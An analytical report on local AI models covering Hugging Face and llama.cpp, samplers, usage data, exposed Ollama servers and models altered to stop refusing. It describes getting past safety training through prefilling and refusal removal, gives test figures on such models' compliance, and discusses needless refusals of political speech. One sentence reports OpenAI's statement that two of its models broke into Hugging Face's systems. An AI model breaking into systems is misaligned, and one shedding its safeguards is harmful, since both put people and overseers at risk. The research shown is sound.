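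The open licence limits Hugging Face's control over llama.cpp. If the company neglected the software or made it worse, others could continue from the existing code, as Kawrakow already does with ik_llama.cpp. They would need people able to review several changes a day, and most of those people now work for Hugging Face. Users can set llama.cpp to download from another hub, such as China's ModelScope, but few people change a default that works. The study shows that Hugging Face could steer local AI, but it gives no example of the company blocking a competitor or delaying a rival's code.

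The researchers thought Hugging Face's influence depended on its neutrality, since competing companies would share a platform only if none of them controlled it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because it didn't want a single dominant investor. On 3 September 2026, Huang announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

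Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would accept models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia hardware. DW reported that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CNBC it would remain a neutral platform inside Nvidia. Gerganov said llama.cpp would continue to support all kinds of hardware, and that Nvidia had been supplying engineers and test machines for more than a year.

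Nvidia has a reason to help, since local models encourage people to buy its graphics cards. But llama.cpp also makes Macs and AMD cards more useful, and Nvidia would gain if they fell behind. It could assign fewer engineers to their problems without removing support for them, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary delays.

In October the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December Nvidia still hoped to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026).

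### Whose copies people download

Hugging Face's records show how often people choose a converted copy over the original. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, from late 2025, Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. For their rankings, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, since many of those downloads are automated.

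Three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models created in the study's last year, though their shares in the paper's ranking add up to 24.4 per cent. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent, more than any original developer. LM Studio's makers run this account, but many of its model pages credit bartowski with the conversion, so a large share of downloads depended partly on one person's work. Comfy had 5.4 per cent, but its files are for generating images and video. Mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's MLX software, had 2.6 per cent.

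These figures leave out downloads from Ollama's registry, which don't count as Hugging Face downloads, so converted copies probably make up a larger share of what people run at home than the study suggests. The table shows how two other measures changed, both weighted by downloads.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of quantised models (%) | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
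| Mean size (billion parameters) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 20.8 |

The median download in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the mean. A few downloads of very large models can produce a gap like this. If 97 people download a model with 0.4 billion parameters and three download the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the mean is 20.5 billion and the median is still 0.4 billion. R1 accounted for 2.8 per cent of downloads of recently created models, so it could explain most of the jump in 2025.

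Longpre and colleagues take the gap as a sign of growing inequality between people with powerful hardware and everyone else. But their figures cover all kinds of models, and only about a fifth of downloads in 2025 were of models that generate text. Many of the others were small models for searching documents or sorting images, which people choose because they suit the task. The median is therefore a poor guide to the size of chat model that a typical home computer can run.

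China's share of downloads of recently created models reached 17.1 per cent, passing the US share of 15.8 per cent. More than half of the downloads were of models uploaded by unaffiliated users or international groups, which the ranking doesn't assign to a country. lmstudio-community counts as international, so its copies of Qwen and Llama models don't add to the Chinese or US totals. The ranking shows who uploaded the files, which is no longer a good guide to who trained the models.

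### What a user takes on trust

Someone who downloads a converted model trusts the uploader to have started from the right weights, used a working version of the conversion script and included the correct template. Few users can check all of this. The obvious test is to run the original alongside the copy, but most people download the copy because the original doesn't fit on their computer.

*GGUF Parser* (2025), a free tool, lets users read the metadata of a file on Hugging Face without downloading the whole file. The metadata can reveal an unexpected design or a missing template, but it doesn't prove where the weights came from. Debian's manual page for *gguf-set-metadata* (2025) describes a standard tool that changes a label with a single command. An uploader could name a file after one model, fill it with the weights of another, and change the labels to match the name.

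Hugging Face also shows a checksum for each large file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A matching checksum confirms that the download is identical to the uploaded file, but not that the conversion was done correctly or honestly. The check also depends on the host's security, because an intruder who could replace both a file and its checksum could fool everyone who relied on that page alone. In July 2026, according to DW, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

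Some PyTorch model files could run hidden code when a user opened them. GGUF removes this danger because a GGUF file contains only data and a template. A malformed file might still exploit a bug in the program that reads it, so it makes sense to keep that program up to date.

Researchers have also shown that quantising a model can change its behaviour, so tests of the original don't guarantee that a converted copy is safe. Some uploaders openly share models altered to stop refusing requests, but nothing obliges them to mention such a change in the file's name or description.

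The simplest precaution is to use a GGUF file from the model's own developer, if there is one. Qwen and Google have both published such files. For other files, if the uploader names the llama.cpp version and the importance matrix, others can repeat the conversion and compare the results. A cautious user can also convert the model themselves, which requires downloading the full-size original weights and having room for the converted files, but doesn't require a graphics card. The user still has to trust the developer and llama.cpp, but not the uploader.

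## How people prompt, configure and serve local models

A downloaded model file supplies only the probabilities for the next token. The user chooses what text goes in, how the program picks each token, and which other machines can connect. With a hosted chatbot, the company makes most of these choices.

### One string of text

The chat template joins the separate messages in a chat window into a single string, with markers around each turn. Most recent models have special tokens for these markers, so ordinary typing is unlikely to produce one.

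If the system prompt is "Answer in one sentence" and the user asks "Why is the sky blue?", a typical template produces a string that starts with a marker for the beginning of the text. The system prompt follows, between a marker that opens the system's turn and one that ends it. The question comes next, between a marker that opens the user's turn and one that ends it. The string finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the training examples, an assistant's reply always followed that marker, so the model writes one. The program stops when the model produces the end-of-turn marker. For the next question, the program sends the whole string again with the reply and the new question added.

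Templates differ in small ways. Gemma 3's has no separate system turn, so it puts the system prompt at the start of the user's first message. Llama's adds the date, so the same question produces a slightly different string each day, as La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. La Rosa also had to leave the opening marker out of the text of Gemma 4 prompts, because llama.cpp adds one itself and the prompt would otherwise have had two.

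If a program applies another model's template, the markers usually break up into ordinary tokens, and the model has to infer from context who is speaking. It often answers well enough that the user doesn't notice the fault. The problem is easier to spot at the end of a reply. If the program stops only at a marker that the model never produces, the model may carry on, write the user's next question and answer that too. To check for this, a user can print the final prompt and compare it with the example in the developer's documentation.

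A hosted chatbot usually has its own system prompt, and customers can only add to it. A local user can write the whole system prompt or leave it out. Either choice changes the model's instructions but not its safety training.

Local users can also write the beginning of the model's reply, which they call prefilling. They put a few words after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues as if it had written them. Starting the reply with a curly bracket, for example, makes the model likely to write JSON, a format that other programs can read. Starting with the first words of a scene avoids a chatty introduction. Prefilling can also get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some hosted APIs have allowed prefilling, but chat websites generally don't.

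For stricter control, llama.cpp can follow a grammar, a set of rules that blocks any token that would break the required format. This would help the compressed models in Kurt's quantisation tests, which often got the maths right but didn't format the answer as instructed. A grammar can guarantee valid JSON, but the facts in it may still be wrong.

The user also sets the context length, which is the number of tokens the runtime can keep at once. A longer context needs more memory for the key-value cache, so some programs start with a limit far below what the model supports. For a long time, Ollama's default was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. When a conversation passes the limit, some programs drop the oldest messages without warning, which a user can easily mistake for poor recall by the model.

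### How the sampler picks a token

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. The sampler converts the scores into probabilities, using a setting called temperature, *T*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T) + … + exp(zₙ ÷ T))

At a temperature of 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and near zero the sampler always picks the top one. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. La Rosa lists default temperatures of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

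High temperatures add variety but also make nonsense more likely. Most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary would be wrong in any given place. Each of these has a tiny probability, but their combined probability can be large. Truncation samplers therefore remove unlikely tokens before one is drawn.

Top-p sorts the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least *p*:

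p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≥ p, with k as small as possible

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, *m*, of the likeliest token's probability:

pᵢ ≥ m × p_max

Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table shows an example from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p to researchers. The model is completing a sentence that says rainbows result from the "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something. The last row gives the combined probability of all other tokens, calculated from the figures above it.

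| Next token | T = 1 (%) | T = 3 (%) | T = 3, then min-p of 0.1 (%) | T = 3, then top-p of 0.9 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| light | 98.3 | 34.4 | 80.9 | 38.2 |
| sunlight | 1.3 | 8.1 | 19.1 | 9.0 |
| water | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| sunshine | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 3.2 |
| a | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| moisture | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.0 |
| all others | 0.1 | 45.8 | 0 | 39.8 |

At a temperature of 3, the combined probability of the tokens in the last row rises from 0.1 per cent to almost half. Top-p removes only the least likely tenth of the total probability, so about 40 per cent of draws would still come from that row. Min-p sets its threshold at a tenth of the top token's 34.4 per cent, or 3.44 per cent. "Water" falls just below that, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain.

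These figures assume that the sampler applies temperature first. By default, llama.cpp removes tokens first and applies temperature afterwards. In that order, top-p would keep only "light", because its probability of 98.3 per cent already exceeds the 90 per cent cutoff. Min-p would also keep only "light", because no other token would reach the threshold of 9.83 per cent. With only one token left, temperature would make no difference.

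The two samplers can also keep the same words when the model is less certain. In another of the paper's examples, a story continues after "The battle that ensued". The most likely next words are "was" (70.3 per cent), "lasted" (9.5), "between" (6.2) and "left" (4.5). With llama.cpp's sampler order, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.05 would both keep only these four. People who switch between the samplers in llama.cpp may therefore notice much less difference than the table suggests.

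### Min-p and its critics

Min-p came from the hobbyist community. Andrew Baker, one of the paper's authors, had the idea, tested it and shared it with other hobbyists. He and his co-authors describe it as a passion project to see whether small open models could write diverse and interesting stories. Another hobbyist, Romain Dal Maso, created the comparison in the table above.

Local users could try min-p as soon as someone added it to a runtime, whereas customers of a hosted model had to wait for the company to offer it. One customer complained in *Min P Sampler Should be Available*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the lack of min-p was "actively hurting" their projects. llama.cpp's server now applies min-p by default at 0.05, along with a top-p of 0.95 and top-k, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens, so many people use min-p without having chosen it. Nguyen and colleagues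 advise against combining min-p with other truncation samplers, because people have tuned each sampler's settings for use on its own.

"Turning Up the Heat", the paper that introduced min-p, was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It reports tests of Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the school maths test, at several temperatures. At 1.5, the model scored 18.4 per cent with min-p and 0.7 per cent with top-p. At 0.7, it scored 35.2 per cent with min-p and 36.1 per cent with top-p. Someone who wanted correct answers would use the lower temperature, where the choice of sampler hardly mattered.

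They also tested Mistral 7B on GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the model scored 26.3 per cent with min-p and 6.5 per cent with top-p. Min-p kept the output coherent enough to give a valid answer, but the 26.3 per cent score is no evidence that the model knew the science.

According to a 2025 blog post by Rylan Schaeffer, a Stanford doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to believe that selective reporting could make any sampler look best. Schaeffer offered to help, which led to a critical paper, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025).

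Schaeffer and colleagues started with the human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to score the quality and diversity of stories that Llama 3 70B wrote using min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling, but at first left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with both alternatives at three temperatures, on quality and diversity separately. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons, but in only one after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than min-p.

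Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, at 31 temperatures. They tried the same number of settings for each sampler, because trying more settings gives more chances of a lucky score. With equal tuning, min-p did about as well as the others. When Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the test had used a prompt format meant for Llama models, Schaeffer's group repeated it with the standard format, and min-p came out ahead on two of 12 models.

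They also checked a claim that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p and had a combined 1.1 million stars. Those figures came from searching GitHub for "min-p", which also finds unrelated projects. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the claim, but the official overseeing the paper's review had already cited it as evidence of the method's impact. Their revised paper instead counts the stars of frameworks that include min-p, which shows that it is widely available but not how many people use it.

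Nguyen and colleagues responded by running a second human study and revising the paper. They restored the missing ratings and, in a test of creative writing, replaced top-p's score of 50.07 with 50.43, the better of its two results. They still conclude that min-p improves both quality and diversity, and say the second study supports this. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's advantages in that study came at settings where every sampler scored below its best. They also say that one of the study's averages for min-p should be 5.80, not 7.80.

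The first human study gives little support for a large advantage of min-p over plain sampling, or for a firm claim that there is none. Min-p's best diversity score was 7.96 out of 10, at a temperature of 2, while plain sampling scored 7.66 at a temperature of 1. The standard error of each score was about 0.2, so the gap could be due to chance. Everyone also rated the same three stories for each setting. More participants would have made those ratings more precise, but couldn't have shown whether the sampler's other stories were as good.

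La Rosa's test from September 2026 explains much of the disagreement about accuracy. It compared 13 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. The heavy losses came from responses that ran to the length limit, often in nonsense, or never stated an answer, rather than from more wrong answers.

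At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation sampler clearly improved the models whose accuracy held up. The largest gain was 3.3 points, though the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to 9. At 1.3, every sampler helped the models that had lost accuracy, and the best one usually recovered nearly all of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B benefited even at 1.0. Hermes-3, a different fine-tune of the same base model, lost only half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B at 1.3, so sampler advice for one fine-tune may not suit another.

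These results support Schaeffer and colleagues at everyday temperatures and Nguyen and colleagues at high ones. They don't show which sampler produces better stories, because La Rosa tested only questions with a single correct answer, 50 from each test. When a model starts to ramble, lowering the temperature is the simplest thing to try.

Researchers continue to design samplers for extreme settings. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), an AI judge compared a new sampler's answers with those produced by always picking the most likely token, and preferred the new sampler's in 52.8 per cent of cases, even at a temperature of 10. But La Rosa notes that the paper's GSM8K scores for top-k, top-p and min-p were within a point of one another at a temperature of 1.0.

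### What people do with open models

The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of hosted models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reported that role-play made up about 52 per cent of the tokens that open models processed there. Programming made up 15 to 20 per cent, with smaller shares for translation, general questions and education.

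The researchers, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, didn't read any conversations. Google's text classifier sorted about 0.25 per cent of prompts, using up to the first 1,000 characters of each. Customers had agreed to this in return for lower prices. The study counted everything labelled adult as role-play, so that category may include other sexual writing. Across open and closed models, nearly 60 per cent of role-play tokens were labelled as role-playing games and 15.4 per cent as adult.

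The role-play share is measured in tokens, which count text rather than people, so it could come from a fairly small number of people who chat for hours. A chat program resends the earlier conversation with each message, so long chats use a great many tokens. Suppose a character's description takes 1,000 tokens, and someone sends it 100 messages of 50 tokens each and gets replies of 200 tokens. The service would process about 1.36 million tokens, of which the replies make up only 20,000.

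Hosted traffic is also only a proxy for local use. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that people most often run small models themselves, and OpenRouter has no record of that use. People who run a model at home to keep their files confidential are especially unlikely to send those files through OpenRouter. But some of its customers probably belong to the local-model community, since many hobbyist programs can switch between local and hosted models.

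OpenRouter's traffic has also changed since the study. By mid-2026, models from Chinese open-model developers made up more than half of its usage, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). In the 2025 data, role-play made up about 33 per cent of the tokens for those developers' models, while programming and technology together made up 39 per cent. If that pattern has held, role-play's share of all open-model use is now well below 52 per cent.

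#### Coding and agents

Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens because they include code and the results of earlier steps. At 822 tokens per second, an 8B model takes 24 seconds to read 20,000 tokens, unless the runtime has already cached most of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, a cache of 20,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 GB.

An agent program's prompt includes a list of tools the model can use, such as one that opens a file. To use a tool, the model writes a request. The program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and has the model continue. The chat template also determines the format of these requests. If the template is faulty, the program may treat a request as ordinary text and not run the tool.

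Programming is also where hosted open models face the strongest competition. Proprietary models still handled most programming traffic on OpenRouter in 2025. Among open models, programming made up 40 to 60 per cent of the tokens for Alibaba's Qwen models, whereas role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds for DeepSeek's.

#### Private documents

People often describe asking local models about private documents, but nobody has a good figure for what share of local use this makes up. A large collection of documents won't fit into a prompt, so the program first splits it into passages. A small embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the prompt.

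The main model receives only the passages the search retrieves. If the search misses the right one, the model may answer from its general knowledge and sound just as confident. Users can check for this by having the program show the passages alongside the answer. Switching to a larger model won't help if the relevant passage isn't in the prompt.

#### Characters and stories

SillyTavern is a free role-play program that runs on the user's computer and connects to either a local runtime or a hosted model. People share its characters as cards, which are picture files with text stored inside. A card typically contains a description of the character, the setting, an opening message and sample dialogue. SillyTavern inserts this text into the prompt ahead of the conversation, so a card works largely as a system prompt.

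The model also tends to imitate the style of the opening message, so a long, descriptive opening tends to produce long, descriptive replies. Users can add a lorebook, a collection of notes about the story's world. SillyTavern inserts a note only when a related keyword appears in the conversation, which leaves more of the context for the story. Users can also edit the model's replies, and the model then continues from the edited version.

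Most research on this kind of role-play looks at Character.AI, a hosted service that runs its own models. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million English-language characters. Many came from books, games and shows, and common storylines included arranged marriages and toxic relationships. The messages often portrayed the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters. The researchers collected characters by following links between users, starting with those featured on the front page, so they may have missed users with few connections.

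*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined character descriptions and Reddit posts by Character.AI users, and found two main uses, intimate or romantic role-play and exploring fictional stories. The study shows what attracts people to role-play, but not who does it locally. Local users can also choose the model, sampler and full prompt, which Character.AI's customers can't. People role-play with proprietary models too, which handled 42 per cent of role-play traffic on OpenRouter in late 2025, down from about 70 per cent in May.

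### How a private server becomes public

Someone who wants to use a model from a phone or another computer can change Ollama's local-only default address, `127.0.0.1`, to `0.0.0.0`. Ollama then accepts connections through any network the machine is on. A home router will usually still block connections from the internet. But on a rented server with a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can connect and use the model, because Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default.

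SentinelOne and Censys recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. They repeatedly scanned internet addresses and queried any Ollama server they found for its models and what those models could do, which produced 7.23 million observations. They saw 36 per cent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, each appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76 per cent of the observations.

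SentinelOne writes that these persistent hosts generate most of the activity, but the figure only measures how often the scanners found them, so an unused server that never goes offline would count as highly active. The number of hosts seen once may also be too high, because internet providers often change home customers' addresses, which can make one computer look like several.

In the scan, the Q4_K_M quantisation format was on 48 per cent of the hosts, and 4-bit formats made up 72 per cent of all formats observed. SentinelOne worries that a flaw in such a common format could affect many servers at once.

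More than 48 per cent of hosts reported support for tool use. Ollama reports tool support when a model and its template can produce tool requests, but a separate program has to supply the tools and carry out the requests. The figure therefore shows how many servers had a suitable model, not how many would let a stranger open files or run commands. SentinelOne takes it as a sign that the servers connect to other software, but it is weaker evidence of this than SentinelOne suggests.

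Exposure is still risky because strangers can use the owner's hardware to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. If an exposed program also searches private documents, strangers may be able to get at the contents by asking. SentinelOne found hosts with both chat and embedding models, which is consistent with document search, but gives no count. About 5,000 hosts would be especially useful to an attacker because they were capable and online 87 per cent of the time on average. The report describes how attackers could use such servers but doesn't document any cases.

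SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1 per cent of the total, with standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell the model to ignore its safety limits. The count is a minimum because the scanners could read only prompts that Ollama stored with a model, not those that a program such as SillyTavern sends with each message. SentinelOne doesn't say how many system prompts it could read in total, so the share that looked harmful can't be calculated.

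Those 201 prompts are also weak evidence of their owners' intentions. Ollama lets people package a prompt with a model, so some owners may have downloaded the prompt without reading it. Someone could also use such a prompt to write violent fiction, or the prompt might not work. Evidence of misuse would have to come from the requests people send, which the scan didn't record.

In a smaller investigation, the security company UpGuard (2025) did see some requests by examining exposed llama.cpp servers, which can reveal the prompts they are processing. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025) gives the company's count of about 400 servers, of which 117 were leaking prompts. Hou and colleagues had counted 4,234 llama.cpp services in April 2025, so UpGuard probably saw only part of the total.

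UpGuard checked the servers every minute for 24 hours and collected about 1,000 prompts in English, Russian, French, German and Spanish. According to a WIRED report in the AI Incident Database, three servers were running role-play with ready-made characters, and the role-play on two of them was overtly sexual. Some scenarios involved the sexual abuse of children.

These prompts are direct evidence of harmful use, but they come from very few servers. Readers of Kost's headline about AI chatbots could think that all 117 were running sexual role-play. UpGuard couldn't identify the websites or services behind the leaks. The use of several languages and ready-made characters seems more like a small commercial service than one person's home computer. If so, its customers may not have known that their messages were going through an exposed server.

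Owners can avoid most of this by leaving Ollama's default address unchanged. Those who need access from elsewhere can use a private network, as the software firm Caktus does, or put a password-protected program in front of the server. The safest test is to try connecting from outside, for example from a phone with its Wi-Fi turned off.

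## Models altered to stop refusing

Some users want a model that doesn't refuse requests at all. People can remove a model's refusals by retraining it or editing its weights, and they call the result an uncensored model. Others can compress, share and run it like any other model file. Models described as uncensored can still refuse some requests. In *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user asked what "uncensored" meant after the model refused a request as illegal and dangerous.

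### The case for them

Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin models, published an early defence of such models in May 2023. In *Uncensored Models*, he wrote that most refusals in the community's models came from ChatGPT's replies, which developers had used as training data. The models had also picked up what he saw as American popular culture and a liberal political bias. He argued that no set of values was right for everyone, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved a model of their own.

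Hartford also listed legitimate uses that refusals hindered. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder. Adults may want erotic role-play, which he pointed out is legal. Someone can be curious how a bomb works without intending to build one.

His essay reproduces a refusal from the training data of WizardLM, an early community model. The request is a word puzzle in which a spy must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success. The reply declines to assist in "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". A useful reply would have pointed out that the list has only five quotations, too few for the message's 13 letters.

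Hartford's most direct argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and his car did what he wanted, and he didn't see why a program on his own machine should refuse his requests. His practical reason was that people who want to give a model their own rules need one that follows instructions but doesn't already have someone else's rules built in.

Many community models of 2023 refused requests because they had copied ChatGPT, whereas the large developers now deliberately train their open-weight models to refuse. But there is now better evidence that refusals can be needless. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, used an internet address in Australia to ask models for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with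 restrictive governments, compared with 14 per cent of those about permissive ones.

Other research supports Hartford's point that refusals follow particular norms. Pan and Xu found in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese models refused substantially more often than models from elsewhere. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages for *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* and found that moderation varied sharply with the user's location and language.

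In Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, a discussion of the Oversight Board's findings, one reader recommended uncensored open-weight models as a free alternative. Those would help when a model can write something, such as a flyer, but refuses to. But the Board suspected that models had also absorbed bias from their training data, and removing refusals doesn't correct biased answers.

People seem to alter models for adult fiction far more often than for hacking, judging by the makers' descriptions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, sorted 11,598 models by the uses their makers mention. Makers mentioned adult role-play for 3,446 models, adult storytelling for 2,369 and offensive cybersecurity for 413, and many models were in more than one group. Security testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, ask for much the same help as criminals would, so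 ordinary models often refuse them. The company WhiteRabbitNeo has published several models for security testing. Makers mentioned medical advice or anatomy for 390 models, and these subjects can also trigger refusals.

### Objections

Hartford accepted that a public chatbot should refuse dangerous requests, and that spreading instructions for making bombs "is not a worthy goal". He thought users were responsible for what they did with a model, as they are for what they do with a knife or a car. He later published a rebuttal he had asked GPT-4 to write. Its argument was that he had overlooked the inherent risk of misuse. Hartford saw some validity in both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

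His ownership argument supports changing the copy on one's own computer. He also wanted the community to publish altered models, but the argument doesn't justify that, because a published model reaches people with very different purposes. The toaster comparison also leaves out other people, such as scam victims, who have no say in how a scammer sets up a computer.

Users can also come to harm. 404 Media criticised the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding uncensored AI that would answer questions about suicide methods. Hartford wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals, and a commenter on his essay asked whether this would simply replace one bias with another.

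The ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, warns that bad actors can quickly adapt open models to spread antisemitic and dangerous material. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, quotes a similar warning from George Kurtz, who runs the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Kurtz told a conference in November that advanced AI was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". His company benefits from such fears, but anyone can download these models.

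A harder problem for Hartford's case is that people usually want to remove only a few refusals, but the alteration removes many kinds at once. A novelist who wants a convincing murderer gets a model that will probably also write a phishing message. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that unmodified models complied with almost no requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, while modified models complied with more than 75 per cent.

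Sokhansanj suggests that fewer people would want uncensored models if they could adjust an ordinary one to their own values. Hartford similarly proposes letting people add their own rules, but starting from a model with no refusals.

### How many there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, has the most detailed count of uncensored models. It separates the originals from the compressed copies that other people make of them. The table compares it with three other counts of models on Hugging Face.

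| Source | Data up to | Models, including copies | Method |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Links to known uncensored models and training data |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 11,635 | Keywords and known accounts, then an AI classifier |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | Tags meaning "uncensored" |

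The figures differ mostly because their methods differ, so they don't show a trend. The most recent figure is the lowest because it includes only models with certain tags.

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models altered to stop refusing, using 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese. It also collected everything from 15 accounts known to produce many such models. This gave 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted, rejecting 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published since January 2024, along with 547 merges and 178 datasets.

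People produced more of these altered models after a tool released in late 2025 automated the work. The average rose from about 89 new originals a month in the previous 22 months to about 338 a month in the next four and a half months. The number of accounts that had produced at least one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. One account altered models from 72 families in 79 days.

The tool doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 a month were well above the earlier average of 89. Some makers may have used the tool without mentioning it, since 21 per cent of originals give no sign of the method. The earlier average also covers nearly two years of growth, so production may already have been above 89 a month just before the tool's release.

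Producers generally work with popular models that fit on home computers. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41 per cent of the entries 10a Labs found. The share of new entries based on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since been between 43 and 51 per cent. Most of these are versions of Qwen, which grew more popular among ordinary users over the same period.

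These totals are uncertain. GPT-5 classified each candidate once, nobody checked a sample by hand, and 10a Labs didn't measure how often the classifier was wrong. A keyword search misses altered models with ordinary names and can pick up unaltered models whose names suggest otherwise. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", for example, but a role-play model may still refuse dangerous requests. The biggest producers may also look more dominant than they are, because everything from 15 productive accounts was collected, while others were found only through keywords.

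The number of altered models does not show how many people use them. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, the pages that host the models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model, had 38.4 million. Download counts do not show the number of users either.

The top five accounts were responsible for 60.6 per cent of the downloads. Sokhansanj's abstract attributes roughly this share to the top 5 per cent of accounts, which must be a slip, because the top 20 accounts, fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,303, had 85.8 per cent.

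Sokhansanj also reports that quantised versions made up 47.5 per cent of repositories but only 10.1 per cent of downloads, and concludes that users prefer uncompressed models. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a single account that mainly publishes quantised copies had 21.5 per cent of all downloads. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and probably missed much of it.

### What they will answer

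Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe requests. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, Sokhansanj revised them, and GPT-5 judged whether each model had complied. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified ones. An earlier preprint of the paper gave 74.1 per cent for the modified models, a figure 10a Labs still quotes.

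The grading seems sound, since GPT-5 and Sokhansanj agreed on whether the model had complied in 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300 replies. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family rather than drawing them at random, so the 80 per cent figure may not be typical of the models people download. Among the unmodified models, one from DeepSeek complied with 39 per cent of requests, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. Altering a model with strong safeguards may therefore change its behaviour even more than the main comparison suggests.

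The requests also varied greatly in how dangerous they were. One asked how to make methamphetamine at home, while another, included because of Chinese regulations, asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Writing the poem counted as complying with an unsafe request, although many people would call a refusal needless. The 80 per cent figure therefore includes both dangerous help and political speech that the Oversight Board wants models to allow.

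The test could also count a reply as compliant when it was incorrect. Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but the test didn't measure this. Only about 3 per cent of the modified models' replies were errors or nonsense. Model size made no clear difference to compliance, and some 14B models complied as often as 70B ones.

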